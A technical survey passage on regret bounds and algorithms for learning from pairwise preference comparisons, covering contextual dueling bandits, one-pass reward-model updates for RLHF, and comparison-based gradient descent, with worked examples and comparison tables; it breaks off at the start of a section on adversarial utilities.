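An online regression oracle makes the predictions. In each round, it receives a context and a pair, predicts the score, receives the outcome (1 or −1), and updates. Its quality is measured by Reg(T), the amount by which its total squared error exceeds that of the best function in F.

Without utilities there may be no best option, so Saha and Krishnamurthy measure best-response regret. In each round, an opponent who knows the true table and the learner's probabilities picks the option that does best against them:

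BR(T) = sum over rounds of max over a of the average of [ f(a, first option) + f(a, second option) ] / 2,

where the average is over the learner's random choice of the pair. This is stricter than regret against a fixed policy, because the opponent can pick a new option in every round.

Under the sigmoid model, the option with the highest utility is the best response to every option, so best-response regret is exactly twice the regret in preference probability against the best option for each context. Utility regret is at most about 2.2 times best-response regret if utility shortfalls are at most 1, and at most about 10 times if they are at most 10.

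The algorithm, MinMaxDB, first gets predicted scores Y(a, b) for all K(K − 1)/2 pairs. It then finds probabilities p such that every option i satisfies

Σ_b Y(i, b)p(b) + 2/(γp(i)) ≤ 5K/γ.

Here γ is a setting of the algorithm, unrelated to the γ in PR-LSVI. The sum is the predicted score of option i against an option drawn from p. If this score is too high, the condition fails and p has to change. The second term keeps every probability above zero. With K = 10 and γ = 1,000, an option predicted to tie gets a probability of at least 0.04, while one predicted to lose 60 percent of the time can get as little as 0.008. The learner draws both options independently from p, shows the pair and passes the outcome to the oracle.

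Suitable probabilities always exist. If the learner knew the opponent's mix in advance, it could copy that mix and tie on average. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves does not matter in such a game, so there is a mix that works against every opponent. Finding it is a convex problem with K unknowns, so the extra computation is polynomial in K.

The proof shows that regret in a round is at most γ/4 times the expected squared prediction error plus 5K/γ. Summing over T rounds gives

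BR(T) ≤ (γ/4)Reg(T) + 5KT/γ,

and the best γ makes both terms equal, so BR(T) is at most √(5KT·Reg(T)). For 10 options, a million rounds and Reg(T) = 200, the best γ is 1,000 and the bound is 100,000, or 0.1 per round.

This bound does not include κ explicitly, but the oracle's regret, Reg(T), can depend on it. For sigmoid predictions with d features, Saha and Krishnamurthy list two efficient oracles. GLMtron, a simple gradient-style method, has Reg(T) of order √T, which gives regret of order √K·T^(3/4) without κ. A second-order version has Reg(T) of order κ²d log T, which gives regret of order κ√(dKT log T). For d = 10 and κ = 22,000, the second bound becomes smaller than the first only after roughly 10^22 rounds.

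A slower algorithm can remove κ and keep the √T rate. For a finite class F, an oracle that weights every function by its past accuracy keeps Reg(T) to at most 2 log|F|. With one function for each point on a fine grid of θ values, log|F| is about d log T, so regret is of order √(dKT log T). But the oracle must update every grid point, and with ten weights and only 100 values for each, the grid has 10^20 points.

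### Offline regression

An online oracle has to predict well on any sequence of inputs, while an offline oracle only has to fit a fixed dataset, as standard machine learning software does. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) describes the offline requirement as milder because offline regression has more statistical guarantees and simpler algorithms. However, the established results for offline oracles require contexts to be drawn independently from one distribution.

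For numerical rewards, *Bypassing the Monster* (2020) gives an algorithm with optimal regret of order √(KT log|F|) that makes O(log T) calls to an offline oracle, while a comparable online method needs O(T). Over a million rounds, a learner that refits whenever its data doubles makes about 20 calls. MinMaxDB updates its oracle a million times over the same period, and with 10 options it needs 45 predictions per round.

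Saha and Schapire (2025) use offline regression oracles to learn from pairwise comparisons in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*. They also assume a function that maps each context to a table of preferences, and they measure best-response regret. For K options, they prove a bound of Õ(K√T), which also depends on the oracle's accuracy. The O(log T) count of oracle calls for numerical rewards doesn't automatically carry over, because the learner now has to explore pairs.

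The method also covers continuous sets of actions, with regret of Õ(√(dT)). MinMaxDB cannot handle this case, because its bound grows with K and it needs a prediction for every pair. The oracle's error, which grows with d for linear functions, is probably a factor separate from √(dT). That would explain why the √(dT) bound appears to contradict the lower bound of order d√T for linear utilities when the options fill a ball in d dimensions.

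### When preferences do not fit a sigmoid

Suppose people have utilities, but their answers follow a curve other than the sigmoid. In a single-step problem, the learner can still find the best option if it learns the preference table directly and the true table is among those it can represent. Multi-step tasks are harder because policies produce random trajectories, and the learner has to average their utilities.

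Suppose three trajectories have utilities 0, x and 1. One policy always produces the middle trajectory, and another produces each of the other two half the time. The first policy is better if x is 0.6 and worse if x is 0.4. If people always pick the better trajectory, their answers are the same in both cases, so no amount of data can identify the better policy. Wang and colleagues prove that the same problem can occur when the link function is unknown, even if there are only two candidates for it. A learner that wrongly assumes a sigmoid can therefore keep choosing the wrong policy and incurring regret.

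Circular preferences break the model more severely. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70 percent of the time. If the learner has compared only A with B and B with C, a sigmoid fit puts A's utility 1.7 above C's and predicts that A beats C 84 percent of the time, when the true rate is 30 percent. With equal numbers of comparisons for all three pairs, the fit gives them equal utilities, and whichever option the learner then settles on loses to another 70 percent of the time.

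Choosing each of the three options a third of the time solves this problem, because no option beats that mix more than half the time. Such a mix is called a von Neumann winner. One always exists, and it has zero best-response regret. Saha and Krishnamurthy use an extreme cycle, in which every win is certain, to show why the learner must randomize. In that cycle, any fixed pair has a best-response regret of at least 0.5 per round.

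Wang and colleagues extend the von Neumann winner to multi-step tasks by treating learning as a game between two copies of the learner. If preferences depend only on the final state, each copy can run an existing algorithm designed for rewards that change over time, which is efficient for small tables and linear models. For preferences over whole trajectories, they bound the number of samples needed but give no comparable guarantee on running time.

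These results still require the learner's class to contain the true preferences. If it doesn't, sublinear best-response regret is impossible in general, according to Saha and Krishnamurthy. The learner can still achieve low regret against the best policy in a fixed set, but the known algorithm with the optimal √T rate is too slow for most sets of policies. An alternative by Dudík and colleagues (2015) needs only an offline optimization oracle, but its regret grows as T^(2/3).

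Saha and Krishnamurthy also show why a faster algorithm with √T regret would need new ideas. Efficient algorithms for numerical rewards estimate every policy's regret with increasing precision. Suppose A always beats B, A ties with C, and B beats C by a tiny margin. To estimate how far C falls short, the learner must compare B with C, and each comparison adds substantial regret because B always loses to A. Estimating the margin as precisely as the standard proof requires takes a number of comparisons proportional to T, so regret is also proportional to T. This rules out the standard proof but leaves open whether another efficient algorithm could achieve √T regret.

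## Updating the reward estimate in one pass

PR-LSVI avoids the search over pairs of policies, but like most single-step algorithms, it still refits θ̂ to all past comparisons in every round. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) replaces this refit with one step that uses only the newest comparison. (An earlier version of the paper, with different contents, was titled *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*.) For single-step choices with linear utility, the computation per round no longer grows with time, and the regret bound improves from Õ(κd√T) to Õ(d√(κT)).

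### What refitting costs

The likelihood equation for θ̂ has no closed-form solution because the unknown appears inside a sigmoid in every term. It is instead solved iteratively, and each step computes the gradient of the loss on every past comparison. Reaching an accuracy of ε takes about log(1/ε) steps. Li and colleagues set ε to 1/t in round t to keep numerical error small relative to statistical error. Round t therefore takes order t log t time, and T rounds take order T² log T.

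For T = 100,000, that is about 55 billion gradient evaluations, ignoring constants, while a method that uses each comparison once needs 100,000. The learner must also store every comparison. With 4,096 four-byte features per comparison, this takes 1.6 gigabytes, and the total grows with T.

How much this matters depends on what the learner trains. If the features are fixed and stored, one evaluation takes about 8,000 multiplications, and a modern graphics processor can finish all 55 billion evaluations in minutes. If each evaluation requires running two responses through a large network, the full set takes almost two years even at 1,000 evaluations per second.

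Developers therefore retrain only occasionally. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a version of this that trains a new reward model and a new policy after every 400 batches, using all the data so far. Shorter periods between retraining give better results but require more training runs, so the paper proposes updating both models incrementally. For linear models, according to Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Generalized Linear Bandits*, infrequent refitting can reduce the average computation per round to order (log t)². But the learner still has to store all the data, and some rounds need a full pass over it.

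### From an implicit step to a closed form

As before, z_t is the feature difference in round t and o_t is the answer. The loss on this one comparison is

ℓ_t(θ) = −o_t log σ(z_t·θ) − (1 − o_t) log(1 − σ(z_t·θ)).

Its gradient and its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, are

g_t(θ) = (σ(z_t·θ) − o_t) z_t and H_t(θ) = σ'(z_t·θ) z_t z_tᵀ.

The gradient is the prediction error times the feature difference. The Hessian has the slope of the sigmoid as a factor, so it is close to zero when the predicted probability is near 0 or 1.

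Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2022), in *Jointly Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, study a learner that shows one option at a time and receives a yes or no. They observe that the sum of many past losses is close to a quadratic function, which one matrix can summarize. A single loss has flat tails that a quadratic fits badly. Their method therefore keeps the newest loss exact and summarizes the rest. The new estimate θ_{t+1} is the vector of length at most B that minimizes

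ℓ_t(θ) + (1/(2α)) (θ − θ_t)ᵀ W_t (θ − θ_t), with W_t = λI + Σ σ'(z_i·θ_{i+1}) z_i z_iᵀ.

The sum runs over past rounds, and α is a step size, which Li and colleagues write as η. This is a form of online mirror descent, a gradient method that measures each step with a chosen distance, here the one defined by W_t. If the solution is shorter than B, it satisfies

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − α (σ(z_t·θ_{t+1}) − o_t) W_t⁻¹ z_t.

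The step is "implicit" because θ_{t+1} appears on both sides. Solving for it numerically takes order d²(log t)² operations. The basic algorithm starts with a random phase whose length is proportional to κ. Faury and colleagues give a second version that replaces this phase with a test in each round. These tests set aside at most order κ comparisons.

Li and colleagues replace the newest loss with its second-order Taylor approximation at θ_t, following a 2023 paper by Zhang and Sugiyama. The minimum then has a formula, and the update becomes:

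1. Compute W̃_t = W_t + αH_t(θ_t).
2. Move to θ′ = θ_t − αW̃_t⁻¹ g_t(θ_t).
3. If θ′ is longer than B, replace it with the nearest vector of length B, measuring distance with W̃_t. The result is θ_{t+1}.
4. Set W_{t+1} = W_t + H_t(θ_{t+1}) and discard the comparison.

The computation per comparison grows with d but not with t. Each comparison changes the matrix by a multiple of z_t z_tᵀ, so the learner can update the inverse in order d² operations. Step 3, when the learner needs it, can take order d³ operations. For d = 4,096, d² is about 17 million and d³ is about 69 billion.

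### One update by hand

Suppose α is 1, the current estimate is (0, 0), and W_t is a diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 1. The learner then has much more information about the first feature than about the second. The new pair has feature difference (1, 1), and the person prefers the first response.

The model predicted a probability of 0.5, so the gradient is (−0.5, −0.5) and the slope is 0.25. Step 1 adds 0.25 to all four entries of W_t. Step 2 then gives

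θ′ = (0.043, 0.391).

The second weight moves nine times as far as the first, although the gradient is the same for both. The estimated utility difference rises from 0 to 0.435, which raises the predicted probability to 0.607. The sigmoid's slope at 0.435 is 0.239, so step 4 adds that amount to each entry of W_t.

The implicit step would have raised the utility difference to 0.436, almost the same value. Without the curvature term in step 1, the update would have overshot to 0.556.

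The approximation is much worse after an unexpected choice in a poorly explored direction. Suppose the model predicts a utility difference of 5, the quantity zᵀW_t⁻¹z is 10, and the person picks the other response. The implicit step lowers the estimated difference to 0, while the closed-form step lowers it to −4.3, which turns a near-certain prediction into its opposite after a single choice. The proof uses a large λ, which prevents such jumps by keeping every step short.

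### What the curvature-based norm preserves

Plain gradient descent uses the same step size in every direction. Suppose the learner has compared 10,000 well-matched pairs that differ in one feature and 10 that differ in another. Ignoring λ, the corresponding entries of W_t are about 2,500 and 2.5, so an update scaled by W_t's inverse moves the first weight a thousand times less than the second. With one step size for both, either noise would keep disturbing the first weight or the second would take far too long to reach its true value.

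The matrix must also give each comparison the right weight. Faury and colleagues explain that earlier one-pass methods weighted every comparison by the smallest possible curvature, 1/κ. With κ = 22,000, this gives a comparison between equally good options 1/5,500 of its actual curvature. Those methods have regret of order κd√T, and a warm-up phase can't improve it because the update itself uses κ. W_t instead weights each comparison by the slope at the learner's estimate just after that answer.

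The settings in Li and colleagues' proof can cancel this advantage, however. They require

λ = 84√2 · α(dL² + BL³), with α = ½ log 2 + BL + 1.

For d = 4,096, L = 1 and B = 5, λ is about 3.1 million. One comparison adds at most 1 to any eigenvalue of W_t, so after 100,000 rounds W_t is still within about 3 percent of λI, and the update is almost plain gradient descent with a step size of two millionths. Over those rounds the estimate can move by at most about 0.4, while the true θ may have length 5. A usable learner needs a far smaller λ, which the theorem does not cover.

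### Where the gain in κ comes from

The learner first picks the response with the highest estimated utility. It then picks a second response that maximizes estimated utility plus β√(zᵀW_t⁻¹z), where z is the difference between the two responses' features. If the confidence set contains the true parameter, the regret of the round is at most 1.5β√(z_tᵀW_t⁻¹z_t), where z_t is the feature difference for the chosen pair.

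In the standard proof, β is of order κ√d. Li and colleagues measure the estimation error with W_t instead of V. Because W_t already contains the slopes, their β has no factor of κ and is of order √d for fixed B and L, up to logarithmic factors.

The flatness constant κ appears in the bound again when the proof sums the uncertainties. Every slope is at least 1/κ, so W_t is at least V/κ if V starts from κλI. Each uncertainty is therefore at most √κ times its value under V, and the elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of the uncertainties by order √(κdT). Multiplying by √d gives Õ(d√(κT)).

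The improvement is a factor of √κ, which is about 148 for κ = 22,000. Li and colleagues measured a κ of about 172 while training a reward model, which gives a factor of 13. With d = 10, L = 1, B = 5 and a 5 percent chance of failure, the full formula drops below the trivial bound of 10 per round only after about 2 trillion rounds.

Part of that comes from the confidence radius, which grows as (log t)². The estimate θ_{t+1} depends on the answer o_t, so the usual argument about noise does not apply to it directly, and the proof must use an intermediate prediction fixed before the answer. Zhang and colleagues instead use the "mix loss" as the intermediate quantity, which averages over parameters near the current estimate. Their radius grows only as √(log t). At t = 100,000, (log t)² is 133 and √(log t) is 3.4.

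Wu and Sun refit in every round and also have √κ in their leading term, so the smaller power of κ doesn't come from updating in one pass. Ben Yahmed and colleagues also refit and prove a bound of Õ(d√T + κd³), whose leading term doesn't contain κ, so √κ in the leading term is not a statistical limit. For d = 10 and κ = 22,000, their bound becomes smaller than d√(κT) after about 220 million rounds. Li and colleagues show that a learner can discard its data and still keep part of this gain.

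The remaining √κ comes from using the flattest slope in every round. For a learner that shows one option at a time, Zhang and colleagues avoid this factor with the same kind of closed-form update. Their leading term is d√(T/κ*), where 1/κ* is the average slope at the best option. With comparisons, the best pair is the best option against itself, where the slope is 1/4. Their argument probably carries over to comparisons and would remove κ from the leading term without any refitting, but Li and colleagues' theorem does not show this.

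| Method | Feedback | Regret, up to logarithms | Growth of work per round | Stored comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting, standard proof | Pair | κd√T | t log t | All |
| Ben Yahmed and colleagues | Pair | d√T + κd³ | Grows with t | All |
| Li and colleagues | Pair | d√(κT) | Constant | None |
| Faury and colleagues, with warm-up | One option | d√(T/κ*) + κd² | (log t)² | Warm-up only |
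| Zhang and colleagues | One option | d√(T/κ*) + κd² | Constant | None |

The one-option bounds measure regret in the probability of a yes, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

### The version for large networks

A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes 67 megabytes. For a network with 8 billion adjustable parameters, the matrix would have 6 × 10¹⁹ entries, which no computer can store. To save memory, *Efficient Multinomial Logistic Bandit via Frequent Directions* (2026) compresses the matrix with a sketching method, which approximates it using a limited number of directions, and proves a regret bound for the resulting algorithm.

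Li and colleagues avoid storing any matrix. Step 2 of the update needs only the vector v that solves W̃_t v = g_t(θ_t). The conjugate gradient method finds v by repeatedly improving a guess, and it uses the matrix only to multiply vectors. Differentiating the number g(θ)·p with respect to θ gives the product of the Hessian and a vector p without forming the Hessian. This takes about as much computation as a few ordinary gradients. The practical algorithm runs at most three conjugate gradient steps, sets θ_{t+1} = θ_t − αv and leaves out the projection.

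The larger change is to the matrix, which in the practical version is the Hessian of the current loss plus a multiple λ_t of the identity. This multiplier, called damping, replaces all past curvature and rises during training to at most 0.8. Because damping is the same in every direction, the update no longer distinguishes well-explored features from unexplored ones.

In the example above, with damping of 0.8, the new estimate would be (0.385, 0.385) instead of (0.043, 0.391). For a single comparison and linear utility, this update always points along the plain gradient and changes only the step length. With a batch of eight comparisons, the Hessian contains curvature in at most eight directions. W_t keeps growing as data accumulates, but the damping stops growing at 0.8, so this update's steps don't shrink automatically.

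Several parts of the proof therefore no longer apply. Without W_t, the algorithm cannot construct the theorem's confidence set, and the elliptical potential argument cannot be used to bound the total uncertainty. Stopping after three steps and skipping the projection add errors that the analysis leaves out. If training also changes the features, past and present comparisons no longer share one linear model, a case Li and colleagues leave to future work. In their tests on Llama and Qwen models, the practical version trained in about a third of the time at similar accuracy, but the Õ(d√(κT)) bound does not explain that result.

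A developer who trains only the last layer doesn't need these approximations. With 4,096 features, the exact order-d² update takes less computation than running one token through an 8-billion-parameter network.

### Choosing the pair still requires a search

Updating θ takes a constant amount of computation, but choosing the responses takes additional work. With K candidates, Li and colleagues' rule needs about Kd² operations, because it picks the second response after fixing the first. For 100 candidates, that is a hundredth of the operations needed to search all pairs.

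This still assumes a list of candidates. If the options are all possible texts, the regret bound assumes that the learner can still find the best choices exactly, as in Di and colleagues' work. When only the final policy matters, a variant also searches over prompts to find the most uncertain pair. Its final policy falls short of the best by Õ(d√(κ/T)), but the search is even larger.

Random exploration could simplify the second choice. Faury and colleagues show for one-option feedback that the learner can draw a parameter from a slightly enlarged confidence set and pick the best option for it, though this increases regret by a factor of √d. This removes the uncertainty term from the search but still requires an oracle that finds the best option for a given parameter. A language model supplies samples rather than such an oracle, so Foster and colleagues' lower bound on sampling still applies,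 however little computation the update takes.

In their practical version, Li and colleagues sample several responses from the current model and rank them with the reward model. They show the top response and another ranked near the top. This method is easy to run, but it replaces the uncertainty term with a fixed percentile.

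## How one comparison gives a gradient step

The one-pass method updates the reward estimate with little compute, but the learner still needs that estimate and has to search for a pair to show. Comparison-based gradient methods require neither the estimate nor the search. The learner treats its policy's parameters as a point w, asks a person to compare two settings on either side of w, and moves w toward the preferred one. On average, the move follows the gradient of the utility, up to a small error.

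### The update

Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026), in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, work with losses, so let f(w) be minus the utility of the policy with parameters w. With d parameters, each round runs as follows:

1. Draw a random direction u, a vector of length 1, with all directions equally likely.
2. Ask the person to compare w + δu with w − δu, where δ is a small fixed distance.
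3. Set o = 1 if the person prefers w + δu, and o = −1 otherwise.
4. Compute g = −(d/(2γδ)) · o · u.
5. Move to w − ηg, where η is the step size. If this point is outside the allowed set or closer than δ to its edge, move to the nearest point that is not.

γ is the slope of the link at zero. Under the sigmoid model, a utility lead of z gives an average answer of 2σ(z) − 1. The slope of σ at zero is 1/4, and coding the answer as −1 or 1 doubles it, so γ = 1/2. The gradient estimate is then g = −(d/δ) · o · u.

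The length of g is d/(2γδ) regardless of the answer, so the learner always moves the same distance toward the winner, apart from the correction in step 5. Using the wrong value of γ has the same effect as changing the step size.

### Why the average step follows the gradient

Let Δ(v) = f(w + δv) − f(w − δv) be the difference in loss between the two points, and let h(v) be the average answer when the learner compares them. The proof relies on an identity that links the surface of a ball to its interior:

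d · E[h(u) u] = E[∇h(v)],

where E is an average, u is uniform on the surface of the unit ball, and v is uniform inside it. In one dimension the surface consists of the points 1 and −1. The identity then equates (h(1) − h(−1))/2 with the average slope of h between them, which is the fundamental theorem of calculus. In higher dimensions it follows from the divergence theorem, and the factor d appears because the unit ball's surface area is d times its volume.

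Let s(z) be the slope of the average answer at a utility difference of z, so s(0) = γ. By the chain rule, ∇h(v) = −2δ · s(Δ(v)) · m(v), where m(v) is the mean of the gradients of f at the two points. Substituting this into the identity gives

E[g] = E[ (s(Δ(v))/γ) · m(v) ].

If the link were a straight line, s would equal γ everywhere, and the average of g would equal the gradient of f averaged over a ball of radius δ around w. But the sigmoid is steepest at zero, so s/γ is slightly below 1 wherever the two losses differ.

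Lemma 1 of Lu and colleagues bounds the bias this causes. If the gradient of f is never longer than G and the link's second derivative never exceeds M, the bias is at most

(2d/(d+1)) · MG²δ/γ.

For the sigmoid, M is about 0.19, so the bias is below 0.77G²δ. If the link is symmetric and has a bounded third derivative, the bias also has a bound proportional to δ², which for the sigmoid is less than G³δ².

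The order of the steps in this proof affects the size of the bound. A more direct proof first replaces the link with a straight line and then multiplies the error by the large factor d/(2γδ), but its bound is (d+1)/2 times larger, or about 2,000 times larger for 4,096 parameters.

The flatness constant κ does not appear in either bound because the two points are only 2δ apart, so their utilities differ by at most 2Gδ. With G = 10 and δ = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.2, and the slope of σ stays above 0.247 even if the best and worst policies differ in utility by 10 and κ is 22,000. The bias grows as a power of G rather than exponentially, so steeper utilities require a smaller δ.

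### An example with two parameters

Suppose d = 2, δ = 0.1, and the loss has gradient (1, 0) everywhere. If the learner draws u = (0.6, 0.8), the loss is 0.12 higher at w + δu than at w − δu. The person therefore prefers w + δu with probability σ(−0.12) ≈ 0.47 and w − δu with probability 0.53.

The factor d/δ is 20. The estimate g is therefore (−12, −16) if the person prefers w + δu and (12, 16) otherwise. Its mean for this u is about

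0.06 · (12, 16) = (0.72, 0.96).

The second component is large even though the loss doesn't depend on the second parameter. This component cancels over many draws because the direction (0.6, −0.8) is equally likely and gives a mean of (0.72, −0.96). The directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) give means of (1.28, 0.96) and (1.28, −0.96), and the average of all four is (1.00, 0). Averaging over every direction gives (0.9975, 0). The 0.0025 shortfall from 1 is bias caused by the sigmoid's curvature.

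If the person could report the loss difference of 0.12 as a number, the learner would get the vector (0.72, 0.96) from a single query. The person's one-bit answer instead gives it a vector 17 times as long that points the wrong way 47 percent of the time.

Changing δ trades bias against noise:

| δ | Chance that w + δu wins | Length of g | First component of the average g | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
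|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 4 | 0.94 | 800 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 20 | 0.9975 | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.497 | 200 | 0.99998 | 2,000,000 |

Making δ ten times smaller reduces the bias by a factor of 100 but requires 100 times as many comparisons for the same precision. If the loss is curved, a smaller δ also brings the ball average closer to the gradient at w. In practice the learner takes a small step after every answer instead of waiting for a precise gradient, and much of the noise averages out over many steps.

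### Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent

The idea goes back to Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. They wanted to tune a search engine from its users' clicks. Clicks are a poor absolute measure, because people tend to click on higher-ranked results whether or not the results are relevant. But if a page mixes the results of two ranking functions, the clicks can show which function users prefer.

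Their algorithm compares the current point w with a single challenger, w + δu. If the challenger wins, the learner moves w a step in direction u. Otherwise, w stays where it is. In the example above, the challenger in direction u wins 48.5 percent of the time and the one in the opposite direction wins 51.5 percent, so on average w still moves slowly in the right direction.

With the two-sided comparison of Lu and colleagues, the learner needs about an eighth as many comparisons for the same precision. The points are twice as far apart for the same δ, which makes each comparison four times as informative. Using losses as well as wins gives another factor of two.

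Yue and Joachims assume a fixed, strictly concave utility on a convex set of radius R, and a smooth, symmetric link that is steepest at zero. They measure regret in preference probability and add the two shortfalls. With averaging instead, their bound is

λ · T^(3/4) · √(26RdL),

where L is the steepest slope of the link times the steepest slope of the utility, and λ approaches 1 as T grows. The exponent 3/4 comes from balancing two costs. Noise in the steps adds regret of order d√T/δ, while showing points at distance δ from w adds order δT. The two are of the same order in T when δ shrinks as T^(−1/4), and both are then of order T^(3/4).

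The constants are much smaller than in most bounds for estimated utilities. With d = 10, R = 1 and a utility slope of at most 1, the bound drops below the largest possible regret after about 240,000 rounds.

The sigmoid complicates part of the proof. Even if the loss is convex, the probability of losing to the current point w is not a convex function of the challenger, because the sigmoid is concave for challengers worse than w. The probability is convex among challengers at least as good as w, which include the best point, so the gradient at w still leads toward the best point. The factor λ covers the error from sampling points just outside this region.

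### Faster rates for curved losses

Kumagai (2017), in *Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit*, lowers the exponent from 3/4 to 1/2 by also assuming that the loss is smooth (its gradient changes at a limited rate) and strongly convex (it curves upward by at least a constant α > 0 in every direction). The loss is again fixed.

Smoothness makes exploration cheaper. Averaged over directions, a point at distance r from w is worse than w by order r² instead of r. Kumagai's algorithm uses online mirror descent and draws the challenger from an ellipsoid around w. The ellipsoid adapts to the shape of the allowed set, so the challenger never falls outside, and it shrinks as rounds pass. The regret in preference probability, adding the two shortfalls, is at most

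4d√(C · T log T) + a constant.

(As printed, the update moves away from the winner, so an implementation has to swap the two options in the formula for the gradient.)

The constant κ also appears in C, which is proportional to κ/α. The proof requires the probability of losing to w to be strongly convex everywhere between w and the best point, and a flat link weakens that curvature. The bound therefore grows as √κ.

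Kumagai converts the result to utility regret by dividing by the smallest slope of the link, which multiplies the bound by another factor of κ. For the sigmoid, this factor is much larger than necessary: when utilities have a range of 10, κ is about 22,000, but a factor of about 20 is enough.

No algorithm can improve the √T rate by more than a logarithmic factor, even for strongly convex and smooth losses. Kumagai proves this for a Gaussian link by simulating comparisons with noisy ratings, as Saha does for linear utilities.

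### Answers that are equally reliable for small gaps

*Dueling Convex Optimization*, by Saha and colleagues, gets its faster rates by assuming instead that a person identifies the better point with the same probability no matter how close the two points are. For smooth losses, the learner then needs about dβ/(εν²) comparisons to get within ε of the minimum, where β measures smoothness and ν measures how reliable the answers are.

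The update again moves along ±u, but its average is different. For very close points, the answer depends only on whether u points uphill or downhill, so the average of o · u gives the gradient's direction but not its length. In two dimensions, this average has length 0.64 whether the gradient is (1, 0) or (100, 0). The learner therefore performs normalized gradient descent. Its steps don't automatically become shorter near the minimum, so it has to choose a small step size in advance.

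The gain comes from making δ tiny without losing information. Sigmoid answers don't allow this, because they approach coin tosses as the points get closer. In the two-parameter example, the learner would need to repeat the comparison about 1,000 times for the majority answer to be right 97 percent of the time, and about 100,000 times with δ = 0.01. The fast rates therefore don't apply to the sigmoid model. They also require a fixed loss, since these answers can be useless when the loss changes.

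### Links that are flat at zero

Some people may not notice small differences. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences*, cover this case by describing a link by its behavior near zero. A link has degree p if the average answer to a small utility difference z is roughly proportional to z^p. The sigmoid has degree 1, and the next possible degree for a symmetric link with a power series is 3, because the series contains only odd powers.

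A higher degree makes nearby points much harder to compare. If the average answer were z³, a difference of 0.12 would change it by only 0.0017, compared with 0.06 under the sigmoid. Detecting the smaller change would take about 330,000 comparisons, instead of about 280 for the larger one.

The estimator of Lu and colleagues fails for such links because it divides by the link's slope at zero. Saha and colleagues show that the average step of a similar update still points along the gradient, but its length is proportional to the p-th power of the gradient's length. With p = 3, halving the gradient makes the average step eight times shorter, so progress becomes very slow near the minimum. Setting p = 0 gives the normalized step that sign feedback produces. The algorithm can be run without knowing the link, but its settings depend on p and on how quickly the link rises near zero.

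The number of comparisons is of order ε^(−4p) for smooth convex losses and ε^(−2p) for losses that are also strongly convex. Jamieson and colleagues had earlier proved a lower bound showing that the strongly convex rate is the best possible for certain links. With ε = 0.1 and ignoring constants, a smooth convex loss takes 10,000 comparisons if p = 1 and 10^12 if p = 3.

To compare these results with the regret bounds, one can divide regret by T and ask when the average shortfall falls below ε:

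| Method | Answers | Convex loss | Smooth and strongly convex loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and Joachims | Sigmoid and similar links | 1/ε⁴ | No separate bound |
| Kumagai | Sigmoid and similar links | No bound | 1/ε² |
| Saha and colleagues, 2021 | Equally reliable for every gap | 1/ε, if smooth | log(1/ε) |
| Saha and colleagues, 2025 | Link of degree p | 1/ε^(4p), if smooth | 1/ε^(2p) |

For p = 1, the 2025 results have the same exponents as the two regret bounds, but they bound only the number of comparisons, so they don't limit the regret during the search.

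### Several comparisons per round

A system often can't update after every answer, because answers arrive with a delay. In *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences* (Saha, Feldman and colleagues, 2023), the learner asks m comparisons at once, each along its own random direction, and then takes one step along the average of the o · u vectors. With sign feedback, this reduces the number of rounds by a factor of m, as long as m is at most d. The total number of comparisons stays about the same, so this shortens the wait without reducing human effort. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can gain more from m parallel comparisons.

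Asking a person to pick the best of m options helps much less. It reduces the number of rounds only by a factor of about log m, which is the best possible. For example, the learner could show the four points w ± δu₁ ± δu₂. The winner beats the point that differs from it only in the sign of u₁ and the one that differs only in the sign of u₂, so one choice among four options gives two pairwise comparisons, and one choice among sixteen would give four.

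These rates assume that the reliability of an answer doesn't depend on how close the options are. In the usual extension of the sigmoid model to several options, the choice becomes noisier as the set grows, and Saha and colleagues cite earlier results in which larger sets don't speed up learning. Parallel pairwise comparisons still help under the sigmoid model. In the two-parameter example, averaging 100 estimates reduces the standard error of each component from about 14 to 1.4.

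### Computation and its limits

Each step of the basic method takes one query, one vector operation and one projection. The learner stores only w and, apart from the projection, does work proportional to d. For 4,096 parameters, that is tens of thousands of operations, compared with about 17 million for the one-pass update of a reward model. Projecting onto a ball only requires rescaling the vector, but projecting onto a complicated set can take a lot of computation. Kumagai's ellipsoids generally require matrix computations of order d³ per round, but the learner stores only the sum of its past points.

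The method also chooses its pair using a random direction instead of a search, so it needs no list of candidates and no oracle. But each answer carries little information when there are many parameters. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient. If the gradient has length 1 and δ is 0.1, the two points typically differ in utility by about 0.003, and the better one wins 50.08 percent of the time. The method is therefore better suited to tuning a few numbers. Lu and colleagues give as examples the weights in a mixture of reward functions and a setting that controls how a model generates text.

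The regret proofs also require a convex loss, which is a strong assumption for a policy that chooses at random. Suppose a policy with one parameter w picks a response of utility 1 with probability σ(w) and a response of utility 0 otherwise. Its average utility is σ(w), which is not concave, so the loss is not convex.

The proofs assume that the person's answer depends on the difference in average utility between the two policies. This assumption fails if the person sees one sampled response from each policy, because the answer then depends on those two responses. Suppose the current policy always gives responses of utility 0, and a small change in w replaces a few of them with responses of which three in four have utility 1 and the rest have utility −10. The replacements win about 55 percent of their comparisons with the old responses, so the learner tends to move toward the change even though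 it lowers average utility.

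## Regret of gradient methods when utilities change over time

The regret bounds of Yue and Joachims and of Kumagai assume that the utility never changes. In a running system it often changes, because different people answer in different rounds, the tasks vary, and one person's taste may drift. A proof that allows any sequence of utilities within a few limits, such as a maximum slope, covers all of these cases. Theorists call such a sequence adversarial, meaning only that they assume nothing else about it.

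Lu and colleagues let the adversary use its knowledge of the learner's algorithm to choose the losses f_1, ..., f_T, but it must choose them all before the learner makes any random choices. The theorems therefore don't cover a user whose taste changes because of what the learner showed.

### What the learner competes with

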